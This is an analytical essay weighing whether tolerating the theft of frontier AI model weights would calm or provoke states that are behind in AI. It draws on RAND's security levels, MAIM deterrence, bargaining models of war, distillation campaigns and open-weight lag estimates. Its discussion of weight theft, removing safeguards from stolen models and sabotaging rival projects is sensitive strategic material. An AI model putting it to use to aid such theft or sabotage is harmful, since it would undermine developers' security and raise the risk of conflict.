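# Would tolerating the theft of AI model weights make states less or more willing to attack each other's AI projects?

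## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

A state whose companies build the world's most capable AI models has to decide how well to guard them. It can choose security that would stop even a rival government's best spies, which is expensive and slows the work, or security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but probably not a rival government determined to steal the models. In most of the literature, the United States is the leader facing this choice and China is the laggard. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

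Some strategists think the strongest security would make the world more dangerous, because a state that has fallen behind and can no longer steal model weights may attack instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave this critique its best-known form. They expect great powers to sabotage any project that bids for AI dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they warn that an all-out effort to shut out a superpower's spies would fail, hurt the state that tried it and raise the risk of escalation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already described a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The rival may keep pace if its spies can get in, and may use force if they can't. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,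 recommends that those who favour MAIM not pursue the top level of cybersecurity. Delaney's slightly different reason is that weaker security lets rivals see more and makes their cyberattacks work better, so they have less need of missiles.

Those who want to harden, that is, to raise security until even the most capable state attackers probably fail, answer that theft is also dangerous. Each stolen model shrinks the leader's margin, which may tempt the leader to strike before the margin disappears. Theft also speeds up the race, and because it happens in secret, the thief mostly goes unpunished. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma supports the critics, but they also make a point that supports hardening. If the race were close enough for China to expect to win, the leader would no longer have the safety buffer that people cite as a reason for racing ahead. Much of the public pressure for hardening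 comes from a simpler concern about weak security. Former US security officials such as Brianna Rosen and Anne Neuberger want the laboratories to do more because their defences are weak and the models would be dangerous in hostile hands, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

### What a thief takes

Training a modern AI model means adjusting an enormous collection of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, singles them out for protection because they combine nearly everything that is hard to obtain: the training data, the algorithmic refinements, and thousands of years' worth of work by specialised chips. RAND cited training costs of 78 million dollars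 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which newer models have long since overtaken.

Whoever copies the weights can skip all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network into which the weights fit. In 2024, running a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The architecture is hardly an obstacle, because many engineers have to know it, any of them could memorize and leak it, and a clever thief might work it out from the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the thief can then remove the safeguards, improve the model's abilities in harmful fields and use it maliciously, all without the original developer's oversight.

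Stealing access to a model is a much smaller matter than stealing its weights, because the company can cancel the access but can't disable a stolen copy. In 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

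A rival can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale, DeepSeek since at least 2024, and say that it significantly shortens development. Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, which uses the same access that paying customers have, so a laggard could still gain something from the leader's models.

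Model weights are stored as a file, so a spy can steal them by copying the file and leaving the original in place. The owner's model runs as before, and the owner may never learn that a second copy exists, though RAND notes that the size of the files, which run to terabytes, makes copying them easier to monitor. The owner is no longer the only one to have the model. Theft therefore helps the laggard catch up without setting the leader back, whereas sabotage, which means damaging or degrading the rival's project, sets the leader back without advancing the laggard's own project.

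Critics of hardening rely on that difference when they treat theft as the gentler option. But Hendrycks and colleagues put weight theft on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks that degrade a training run, one rung above ordinary spying on a company's staff and messages. If victims also come to see theft as part of an attack, the calming effect the critics hope for becomes less certain.

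### How well developers guard their models

RAND's report also supplied the scale that most people in this debate now use. It runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), and each level describes the attackers a developer can probably keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops opportunistic, low-effort attacks by professionals. A system at level 3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes RAND as saying that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the best of those agencies.

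RAND's security levels 4 and 5 address much the same attackers, but at level 5 the attackers are more determined. A government that thought its survival depended on a rival's model would presumably make stealing it a top priority, so level 4 might slow the theft but couldn't be relied on to prevent it between superpowers. The argument about war and theft is therefore mostly about level 5, and RAND says only that even level 5 could plausibly be claimed to succeed.

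No frontier developer is close to it. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3. Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that they are "not even fully" there. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, but not about the larger point. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its safeguards, and conceded that no frontier developer meets that bar.

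*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written earlier in 2026, likewise places the leading companies at roughly level 3. It credits Anthropic with a few measures closer to level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how much data can leave the network. There are also signs that the companies' security may be below level 3. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI using a rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Stealing a company's weights is much harder than breaking into its systems, but a state intelligence service is also far more capable than a small firm.

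The companies are trying to improve their security, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Reaching level 5 will take more than hiring, though. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues 2026) contains the first detailed draft requirements. It starts with buildings, hardware and workforce, because developers must plan these years ahead, and sets 2028 or 2029 as the target for security that could hold off a nation-state. Waiting is risky, because dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" that nobody can refit to the necessary standard, as Edouard Harris, one of the researchers behind a 2025 study of American datacentres, warned (TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

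The security improvements Rosen lists include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow the development of new models. A leader who fears being overtaken may find that delay the hardest drawback to accept.

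### What tolerating theft means

The United States already tolerates the theft of model weights, in the sense that its companies probably could not stop a top-tier state from taking them. Nobody chose this as a strategy for peace. The question now is whether to leave the situation as it is or spend heavily to end it.

Almost no one who would tolerate the theft of model weights wants them left unprotected. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who would release a model out of conviction. They want layered defences, programmes to catch disloyal staff, access to weights only for people who need it, proper vetting of recruits, and government help in tracking hackers' methods. These measures are demanding, and some go beyond what companies do today.

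They reject the further step of trying to shut out the most capable states. They think it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the people who make American companies good. At most of these companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Those who stayed would have to move to an isolated site. Their objection is partly about feasibility and partly about war, and a reader can accept either part alone. Even if level 5 turned out to be cheap and practical, the worry about frightening a rival would remain.

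They are willing to treat a superpower differently from a terrorist group because the two would do different things with the model. A rival state with a stolen copy is a serious concern, but it has its own cities and economy to lose. Terrorists are far more likely to build a bioweapon, and if somebody publishes the weights, terrorists everywhere will have permanent access to them. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked and could not be recovered. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* supports a similar policy without relying on deterrence. It argues that level 3 suited the models it discussed, since criminals might steal weights that then spread widely. It adds that real assurance would require level 5, but that no company should adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would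 then rush ahead.

A weakness of the policy is that it assumes a state that steals a model will keep others from getting it. The original owner has no say in how well the thief protects its copy, so a leader that tolerates theft by Beijing is also relying on Beijing's security.

### Decisive advantage, and two kinds of attack

The prospect of war arises from the fear that one state could use AI to gain a decisive advantage, a position so strong that rivals could not resist even with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser dominance, in which a state could, for example, wreck another's infrastructure with a cyberweapon while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would need AI that could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work well enough to blunt retaliation.

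Katzke and Futerman name two conditions. The jump in military capability has to be very fast, because rivals can match gradual gains with their own projects or see the danger in time to interfere. It also has to undermine the nuclear deterrent. The usual explanation for such speed is automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, so that a small lead grows into a large gap in capability. Delaney adds that the size of the gap is what matters, because there is no finishing line at which being a week ahead wins everything.

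There is reason to doubt that any of this would happen. Nuclear command systems can run on networks with no outside connection, and Delaney thinks that even an ingenious scheme to disable an arsenal would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. But leaders act on what they expect, so their fears matter more to this dispute than whether those fears are correct. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will come to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States builds superintelligence alone.

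A state with that expectation might launch what strategists call a preventive attack or a preemptive one. In a preventive attack, the attacker sees no imminent threat but thinks the balance of power will shift against it and would rather fight now. A preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues give two preventive examples from the nuclear age: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Writers on AI often blur the two terms. Katzke and Futerman, for example, use "preemptive" for a strike on American datacentres and chip factories before superintelligence exists, which strategists would call preventive.

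A state that is behind in AI has a reason to attack preventively if it fears the leader will gain a decisive advantage, because it will lose the chance to act once the leader is too far ahead. This fear can also lead indirectly to a preemptive attack by the leader. If both governments know that the laggard has reason to strike, the leader may interpret an intrusion into its power grid or a movement of missiles as the start of an attack, and strike first. Preventive attacks depend on uncertain forecasts about AI, while preemptive attacks depend on interpreting the other side's preparations, often in a hurry.

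One simple rule covers both. A state strikes when the chance that the strike works, multiplied by the danger it would remove, exceeds the expected cost of striking:

*p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose a laggard gives sabotage a 40% chance of stopping the leader's project and rates the danger from that project, *D*, at 100 on some scale. It will accept expected losses, *C*, of up to 40. If it rates the danger at only 20, it will accept no more than 8. A decisive advantage makes *D* enormous, which is why a state might consider attacking even a nuclear power. *C* may also be lower than it first looks because, as Katzke and Futerman observe, an attacker might judge that it could keep a limited strike from growing into a full-scale war. A stolen copy of the leader's model can lower *D* for the laggard, which has less to fear from a rival it can match, but it can raise *D* for the leader, which now faces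 a better-equipped rival.

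## Why the chance to steal could calm the state that is behind

Katzke and Futerman argue against an American rush to superintelligence because China would either keep pace by spying or might turn to force. They weren't recommending weak security, which would leave the United States paying for its rival's research as well as its own.

They doubt that anyone could shut spies out completely. People make mistakes, take bribes, give in to blackmail or act out of conviction, and even the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. But a serious attempt could do harm even if it failed, because it might give the state that is behind both more to fear and a better target. Extreme security probably means gathering the work in a few closely watched places, where a rival could cripple the whole project with a single attack.

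Katzke and Futerman also ask what would let a leader race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader might try to conceal its progress, but energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity would probably reveal a project of that size. The remaining possibility is that the rival leaves the leader's project alone because it thinks its own chance of winning is good enough. Access to the leader's weights would help the rival believe it has such a chance.

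Hendrycks and colleagues say that securing model weights against a superpower would raise the risk of escalation, but they don't explain why in that passage. The reason has to come from MAIM itself. A state that can steal the best models has less cause to sabotage its rival's project, but if the leader shuts it out, sabotage may be the main way left to avoid falling far behind. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather superpowers compete to make AI chips and drones than to be the only one with capable AI.

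Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the connection more explicit in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics of MAIM. They write that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. Delaney likewise thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Russia is a slightly awkward example for critics of hardening, since a country with few AI chips would gain the least from stolen weights. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning is strongest where the leader's defences would block both theft and disruption, because a state that could no longer steal might still be able to disrupt.

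Some defences against theft, such as cutting a datacentre off from outside networks, also make the datacentre harder to hack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, mutual deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such defences to missile defence, which Washington and Moscow limited by treaty in 1972 because it could upset the balance that kept either side from striking first. They think that even rumours of a state fortifying its datacentres could cause similar fears. In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, a state that hardened its project and dismissed demands for transparency would confirm its hostile intentions.

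Delaney advises against level 5 security for the same reason, but only for those who favour MAIM. For people who would rather have the United States race ahead alone, Delaney lists nearly the opposite measures, such as hardening datacentres in advance, spreading training over many sites and committing the country to severe retaliation. The choice between the two strategies depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

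### Why the laggard can't rely on a promise

The leader could try to avoid all this by promising not to abuse its power, but political scientists have a well-developed account of why such promises tend to fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) notes that war harms both sides, so two sensible states should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. He argues that preventive wars happen anyway because one side will later have a reason to break the deal, and nobody can force that side to keep its word. He calls this a commitment problem.

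Fearon shows this with a game in which two states divide a prize, worth 1, again and again. In each round the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The rising state would win a war now with probability *p*₁, and later with a higher probability, *p*₂. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other side would give up without a fight, and both of them know this in advance. The most it can offer today is the whole of today's prize. Even that is too little if

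*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *c* is what war costs the declining state, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next round compared with the present one. If they care about the future almost as much as the present, *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. Quite a modest growth in the rival's strength can then be enough to make war rational.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the shift exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what would remain to be shared after each side had received as much as it could secure by fighting. In one version of the game, war permanently destroys a fraction *f* of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by *Δ*. A patient declining state then attacks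 if

*Δ*(1 − *f*) > *f*

Suppose, for illustration, that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and that the leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80%. That rise, multiplied by the share that would survive a war, is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. This is more than the 0.2 that war would destroy, so the laggard fights. If the laggard expected to steal enough to keep the leader's chance from rising above 70%, the product would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it would not fight.

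The same formula also gives a reason to doubt that nuclear powers would fight over AI. If war would destroy more than a third of everything at stake, a state that now has an even chance of winning would not attack even if it were certain to lose a war later. We should therefore expect a preventive attack between such states only if they believe they could keep the fighting limited. Strikes on datacentres might stay limited, but neither government could be sure of that.

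Fearon also argues that a declining state can attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. In 1914 the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push. An American promise to leave China alone would be even harder to believe. Delaney points out that the normal mechanisms of international pressure would no longer apply after a decisive advantage, so the United States could do little beforehand to bind itself afterwards.

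Fearon's analysis includes a way to avoid war that is the closest thing to a theory of tolerated theft. If states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, the rising state may want to give away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. Fearon thinks this explains the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains of their own. Model weights are easier to share than territory, because the leader keeps its copy. But theft isn't a reliable transfer, because the laggard depends on its own spies and the leader has promised it nothing.

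### When the laggard would strike

The general strike condition becomes clearer for the laggard if falling under the leader's domination counts as a loss of 1 and everything else is measured against that. Let *d* be the chance that the leader will come to dominate it, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this, and *c* the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. The laggard strikes if

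*s* × *d* > *c*

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that a strike has an even chance of working (*s* = 0.5) and is expected to hurt the laggard a fifth as much as being dominated would (*c* = 0.2). A laggard that puts its chance of being dominated at *d* = 0.6 will strike, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is more than 0.2. If it expects to steal the leader's models, and this lowers *d* to 0.3, the product is 0.15 and it holds back. With these values of *s* and *c*, the laggard strikes only if *d* is above 0.4.

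| Laggard's situation | *s* | *d* | *c* | *s* × *d* | Does it strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no theft | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Expects to steal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | No |
| Expects to steal; leader's project is on one site | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | Yes, barely |
| Expects to steal; a cheap covert cyberattack is available | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |

The third row of numbers comes from the worry about centralisation. A leader that gathers its project in one place but still fails to keep spies out could end up worse off, since the laggard is no more afraid than before but has a better chance of stopping the project. The last row is more troubling for the critics of hardening. Weak security lets in saboteurs as well as thieves, which makes it easier to carry out the quiet attacks that Delaney prefers to missiles. The chance to steal could thus make a laggard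 less willing to start a war but still quite willing to interfere quietly.

Delaney gives theft as one of several reasons why China might not attack. If AI progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion (the period when automated AI research makes models better very quickly), a large gap may never open. Without a large gap, there is no decisive advantage and so no need to strike. Delaney adds that a shortage of chips could keep China behind even with the same models.

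Delaney also weighs China's strong interest in remaining sovereign against several reasons not to attack: China fears escalation, no clear line would justify an attack, and attacking another country's civilian AI projects is far outside current norms. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that China, if it expected a near-total loss of power, would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. Multiplying this by the 70% chance that China will come to expect such a loss gives about a 42% chance of both. These are one analyst's guesses, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, report that experts differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. But if the probability is anywhere near 42%, even a modest reduction in *d* would be very valuable.

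### Having the model and seeing the model

A state that is behind can use a stolen model to narrow the gap, and can examine it to learn how large the gap was. The second benefit may matter as much as the first. A government that suspects its rival has a model that gives it a decisive advantage, and can't steal the model to check, has to plan for the possibility that the suspicion is true. If the major powers could all steal one another's best models, none of them would have to guess how capable those models were.

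Access through a public website is a poor substitute for stealing the weights, because the laggard can't tell whether it is using the leader's strongest model or one the leader has deliberately weakened. Satellites can show the size of a datacentre but not the abilities of the models inside it.

The theory of war also supports this second benefit. Fearon thinks that rational states fight partly because of commitment problems and partly because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to mislead the other about them. A stolen model is hard, though not impossible, to fake, so it might be better evidence of the leader's strength than the leader's boasts and denials. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a world in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage would be stable only if each side could see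 enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

However, seeing a rival more clearly doesn't always calm a state. In Fearon's game, war happens even though both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims. Powell describes how Britain in the late 1930s at first hoped that Hitler's demands had a limit, but grew surer as it learned more that it faced an enemy it would rather fight than satisfy. A stolen model could alarm a laggard in the same way. Delaney notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's kind of language model can grow into superintelligence. If Chinese spies stole a model that was plainly on its way there, they might become more frightened. The theft would have raised *d* by showing them the danger, and whether the copy then lowered it again would depend on how much use they could make of it.

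Theft could calm the laggard by giving it information about the leader's project or by giving it a comparable model. There are other ways to supply the information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model, though they call this speculative. If it worked, the leader could secure its weights and still show the laggard that no bid for dominance was under way. But if the laggard is calm only because it has a comparable model, inspections can't replace theft.

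### Whether the laggard can count on stealing

A laggard deciding whether to strike is thinking about the future, so what matters is whether it expects to steal the model that could give the leader a decisive advantage. Last year's theft does not ensure that. Let *q* be the chance that it gets the right model in time. To continue the illustration, suppose that a timely theft would bring *d* down to 0.2 and that failure would leave it at 0.6. Then

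*d* = 0.6 − 0.4*q*

and the laggard stays below the turning point of 0.4 only if *q* is above one half. To reach the *d* of 0.3 in the table, it would have to be 75% sure of success. A state that has one stolen model on its servers, but gives itself only a 30% chance of stealing the next important one, would have a *d* of 0.48 and would still strike.

That condition is demanding, because theft is likely to become hardest at the decisive moment. A government that tolerated mediocre security at its companies during ordinary commercial competition might well take over their security once AI began to automate AI research. The best model would also be changing quickly by then, so a copy would lose its value sooner. A laggard that had relied on access for years could suddenly lose its confidence if it saw that access about to close.

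A laggard with good spies has reason to be confident, since no frontier developer is near level 5. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is weak evidence that theft is difficult, because a spy agency that succeeded would be unlikely to announce it. It also means that neither government has a public record from which to estimate *q*.

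Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, thinks that a state's hackers could easily steal the American laboratories' secrets, and fears the theft of an automated researcher that is better than any human. That theft would wipe out the American lead when it mattered most and leave the laboratories no time to spend on safety. Critics of hardening could accept nearly all of this. Because China could erase the lead by theft at that moment, it would not need to attack, provided that Beijing is as sure of its hackers as Harjas is.

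The critique by Hendrycks and colleagues also makes two claims that are in tension, that trying to keep out a superpower would be ineffective and that it would raise the risk of escalation. If the attempt is ineffective, the laggard can go on stealing and its *d* stays low. The attempt could still be dangerous if the laggard wrongly believed that the defences worked, or took them as a sign that the leader was seeking dominance. Both seem possible, but they depend on how the laggard interprets the attempt, so they make a weaker argument than a real loss of access would.

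In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage says that preventing theft isn't hopeless and is sometimes worth the trouble, and that model weights are a good thing to concentrate on. Brundage grants that attackers have large advantages, because they need to succeed only once and states can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Brundage's optimism doesn't refute the fear of war. If anything, it makes that fear more relevant, because better defences shut out the state that is behind more completely.

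### Reassuring the laggard without letting it steal

A leader can also try to lower *d* by convincing the laggard that it would not use a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint. The United States would promise never to use AI to threaten the survival of other states, and would look for ways to make that promise believable. They argue that this option deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best. They see it as serving American interests rather than as a favour to China, because the United States would benefit from avoiding a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

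Patell and Guest acknowledge that restraint faces a commitment problem. A state can make a promise more believable by arranging to suffer if it breaks it, for instance by making the promise in public. But the gains from a decisive advantage might be so large that an aggressive government would willingly accept the harm, and would keep its promise only until it was strong enough to break it. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be too weak to do so. Intentions may also change when a new government takes over, or when total dominance comes within the current government's reach.

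They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to use its advantage this way. More modest measures include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. Delaney describes a stronger version, in which the model would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. A government might be reluctant to limit itself that much. The laggard would also need to check that the rule was really in the model, which is difficult if it can neither steal the model nor inspect it.

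Hendrycks and Khoja reject the whole approach. They think that no state can trust a rival with superintelligence, and that American assurances would not comfort Russia, for example. Patell and Guest reply that states could build trust deliberately, and that the reassurance need not be complete. The laggard is probably unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to destroy its rivals. Suppose the laggard thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 75% chance that the United States will get one. If it is certain that the United States would then destroy its rivals, *d* is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6, and with the same *s* and *c* as before it strikes. If American restraint persuades it that the chance of this is only 50%, *d* falls to 0.3, the same value as with the expected theft.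 Any chance below two in three would be enough to prevent the strike.

If a laggard expects to catch up or gain some other strategic advantage, the reassurance might need to last only until then. Restraint is hard to make credible, but unlike tolerated theft, it would let a leader guard its weights against everyone. A state that wanted level 5 security could therefore still offer restraint to a rival it had just shut out.

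## What stolen weights give a rival, and for how long

Both sides of the dispute assume that theft narrows the lead, but the critics' case against hardening depends on theft narrowing it a lot. A laggard that steals a model and still expects the leader to dominate it has nearly as much reason to strike as before. In the earlier example, a timely theft cut the chance of domination from 60% to 20%. To have that effect, the theft would probably have to bring the two sides close to parity.

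### From a stolen file to a working model

The thief first has to get the model running on its own chips. Software written for one maker's chips needs some adapting before it works well on another's, but this probably wouldn't stop a state for long. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. A stolen American model would come without its makers' help, so adapting it might take longer. Running a few copies would take far fewer chips than training the model did. But a state that wanted the model to do its AI research would have to run many thousands of copies at once, and a shortage of chips would matter a great deal.

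A thief who got a stolen model running would not profit from selling public access to it, according to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*. A country like Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and the company it robbed could respond by releasing its best model. The company could also identify the stolen model, for example if it had trained the model to react to a secret passphrase. Another government might pay 100 million dollars or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts that such sales would bring in much money either. A state would therefore mostly keep the model for itself and use it for surveillance, weapons development or AI research. Of these uses, only AI research would help it build the next model.

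To build on the stolen model, the thief also has to know how the leader trained it. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture and not much else, so the thief would learn little about the training methods. But if the company trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could get the company's secrets by asking the model about them. And a state that is good enough at spying to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the methods, since they are easier to steal.

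Even a thief with the chips, the methods and the staff has only the model as it was on the day of the theft. Sharma, writing about countries that adopt free Chinese models, points out that anyone who downloads a weight file can keep it forever, but that countries come to depend on a foreign supplier for the next release. A thief is in a worse position, because nobody intends to give it the next release.

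A stolen copy loses value as similar models become available to everyone. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu also had strong abilities of this kind, and anyone could download it. A state that had stolen Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would have had about five months' use of it before others could get something similar for free.

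### What a thief could gain in late 2026

Banerjee argues that if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the best models, then the best models' weights aren't worth much more than the free ones. Since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, how far those models lag behind the best also roughly indicates what China can already do without stealing weights.

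The best open-weight model is fairly close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the day a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days on 3 December. Any set of weights, stolen or downloaded, falls another day behind each day unless its holder improves it.

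Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. On cyber abilities, which a government might care about most, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's model six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 sets of tests, gives the longest gap, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

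The private tests probably deserve more weight, because a developer can prepare a model for questions it has seen. Three months is therefore likely to be a low estimate, and Sacks's six to nine months looks reasonable. But all of these figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. What a thief gains is roughly

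*gain* = *g* + *u* − *r*

where *g* is how many months the laggard is behind the best public model, *u* is how many months the leader's best private model is ahead of its public one, and *r* is how long the thief needs to get the copy working. If *g* is 4 and *r* is 1, stealing a public model gains the laggard three months. Stealing a private model that is four months ahead of the public one gains it seven.

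American agencies believe that Chinese companies keep *g* small partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI alleges that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. For example, the agencies accuse Moonshot AI of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had reported in February that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

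Outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, as Just Security acknowledges, so we don't know how large the gap would be without distillation. The three-month figure already includes whatever the companies gained from it, and stealing the weights of a public model would add only a little. But distillation works only on a model the distiller can query, so a laggard that wants a model the leader keeps for internal use has to steal it.

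Stolen weights would also be worth more to China if the United States stopped distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that a crackdown on distillation, together with chip controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

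There still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The agencies' advisory accuses Chinese companies of taking models' answers, not their weights. Nobody can therefore use a known theft to measure how much stolen weights help the thief.

### A model that speeds up research fivefold

Banerjee thinks theft would be most valuable if the leader had an unreleased model that greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose OpenAI were internally using a future GPT-8 that made its research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could speed up its own research just as much, which Banerjee thinks would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

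*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a race between a fictional American company and its Chinese rival, defines such multipliers as the speedup in algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of five, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in five weeks without AI. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of AI progress and additional computing power for the rest. If only the algorithmic half goes five times as fast, overall progress goes about three times as fast, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

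The thief would get the full fivefold speed-up only if it could run as many copies of the model, and as many experiments, as the leader. China probably couldn't. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72%, about seven times as much, to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

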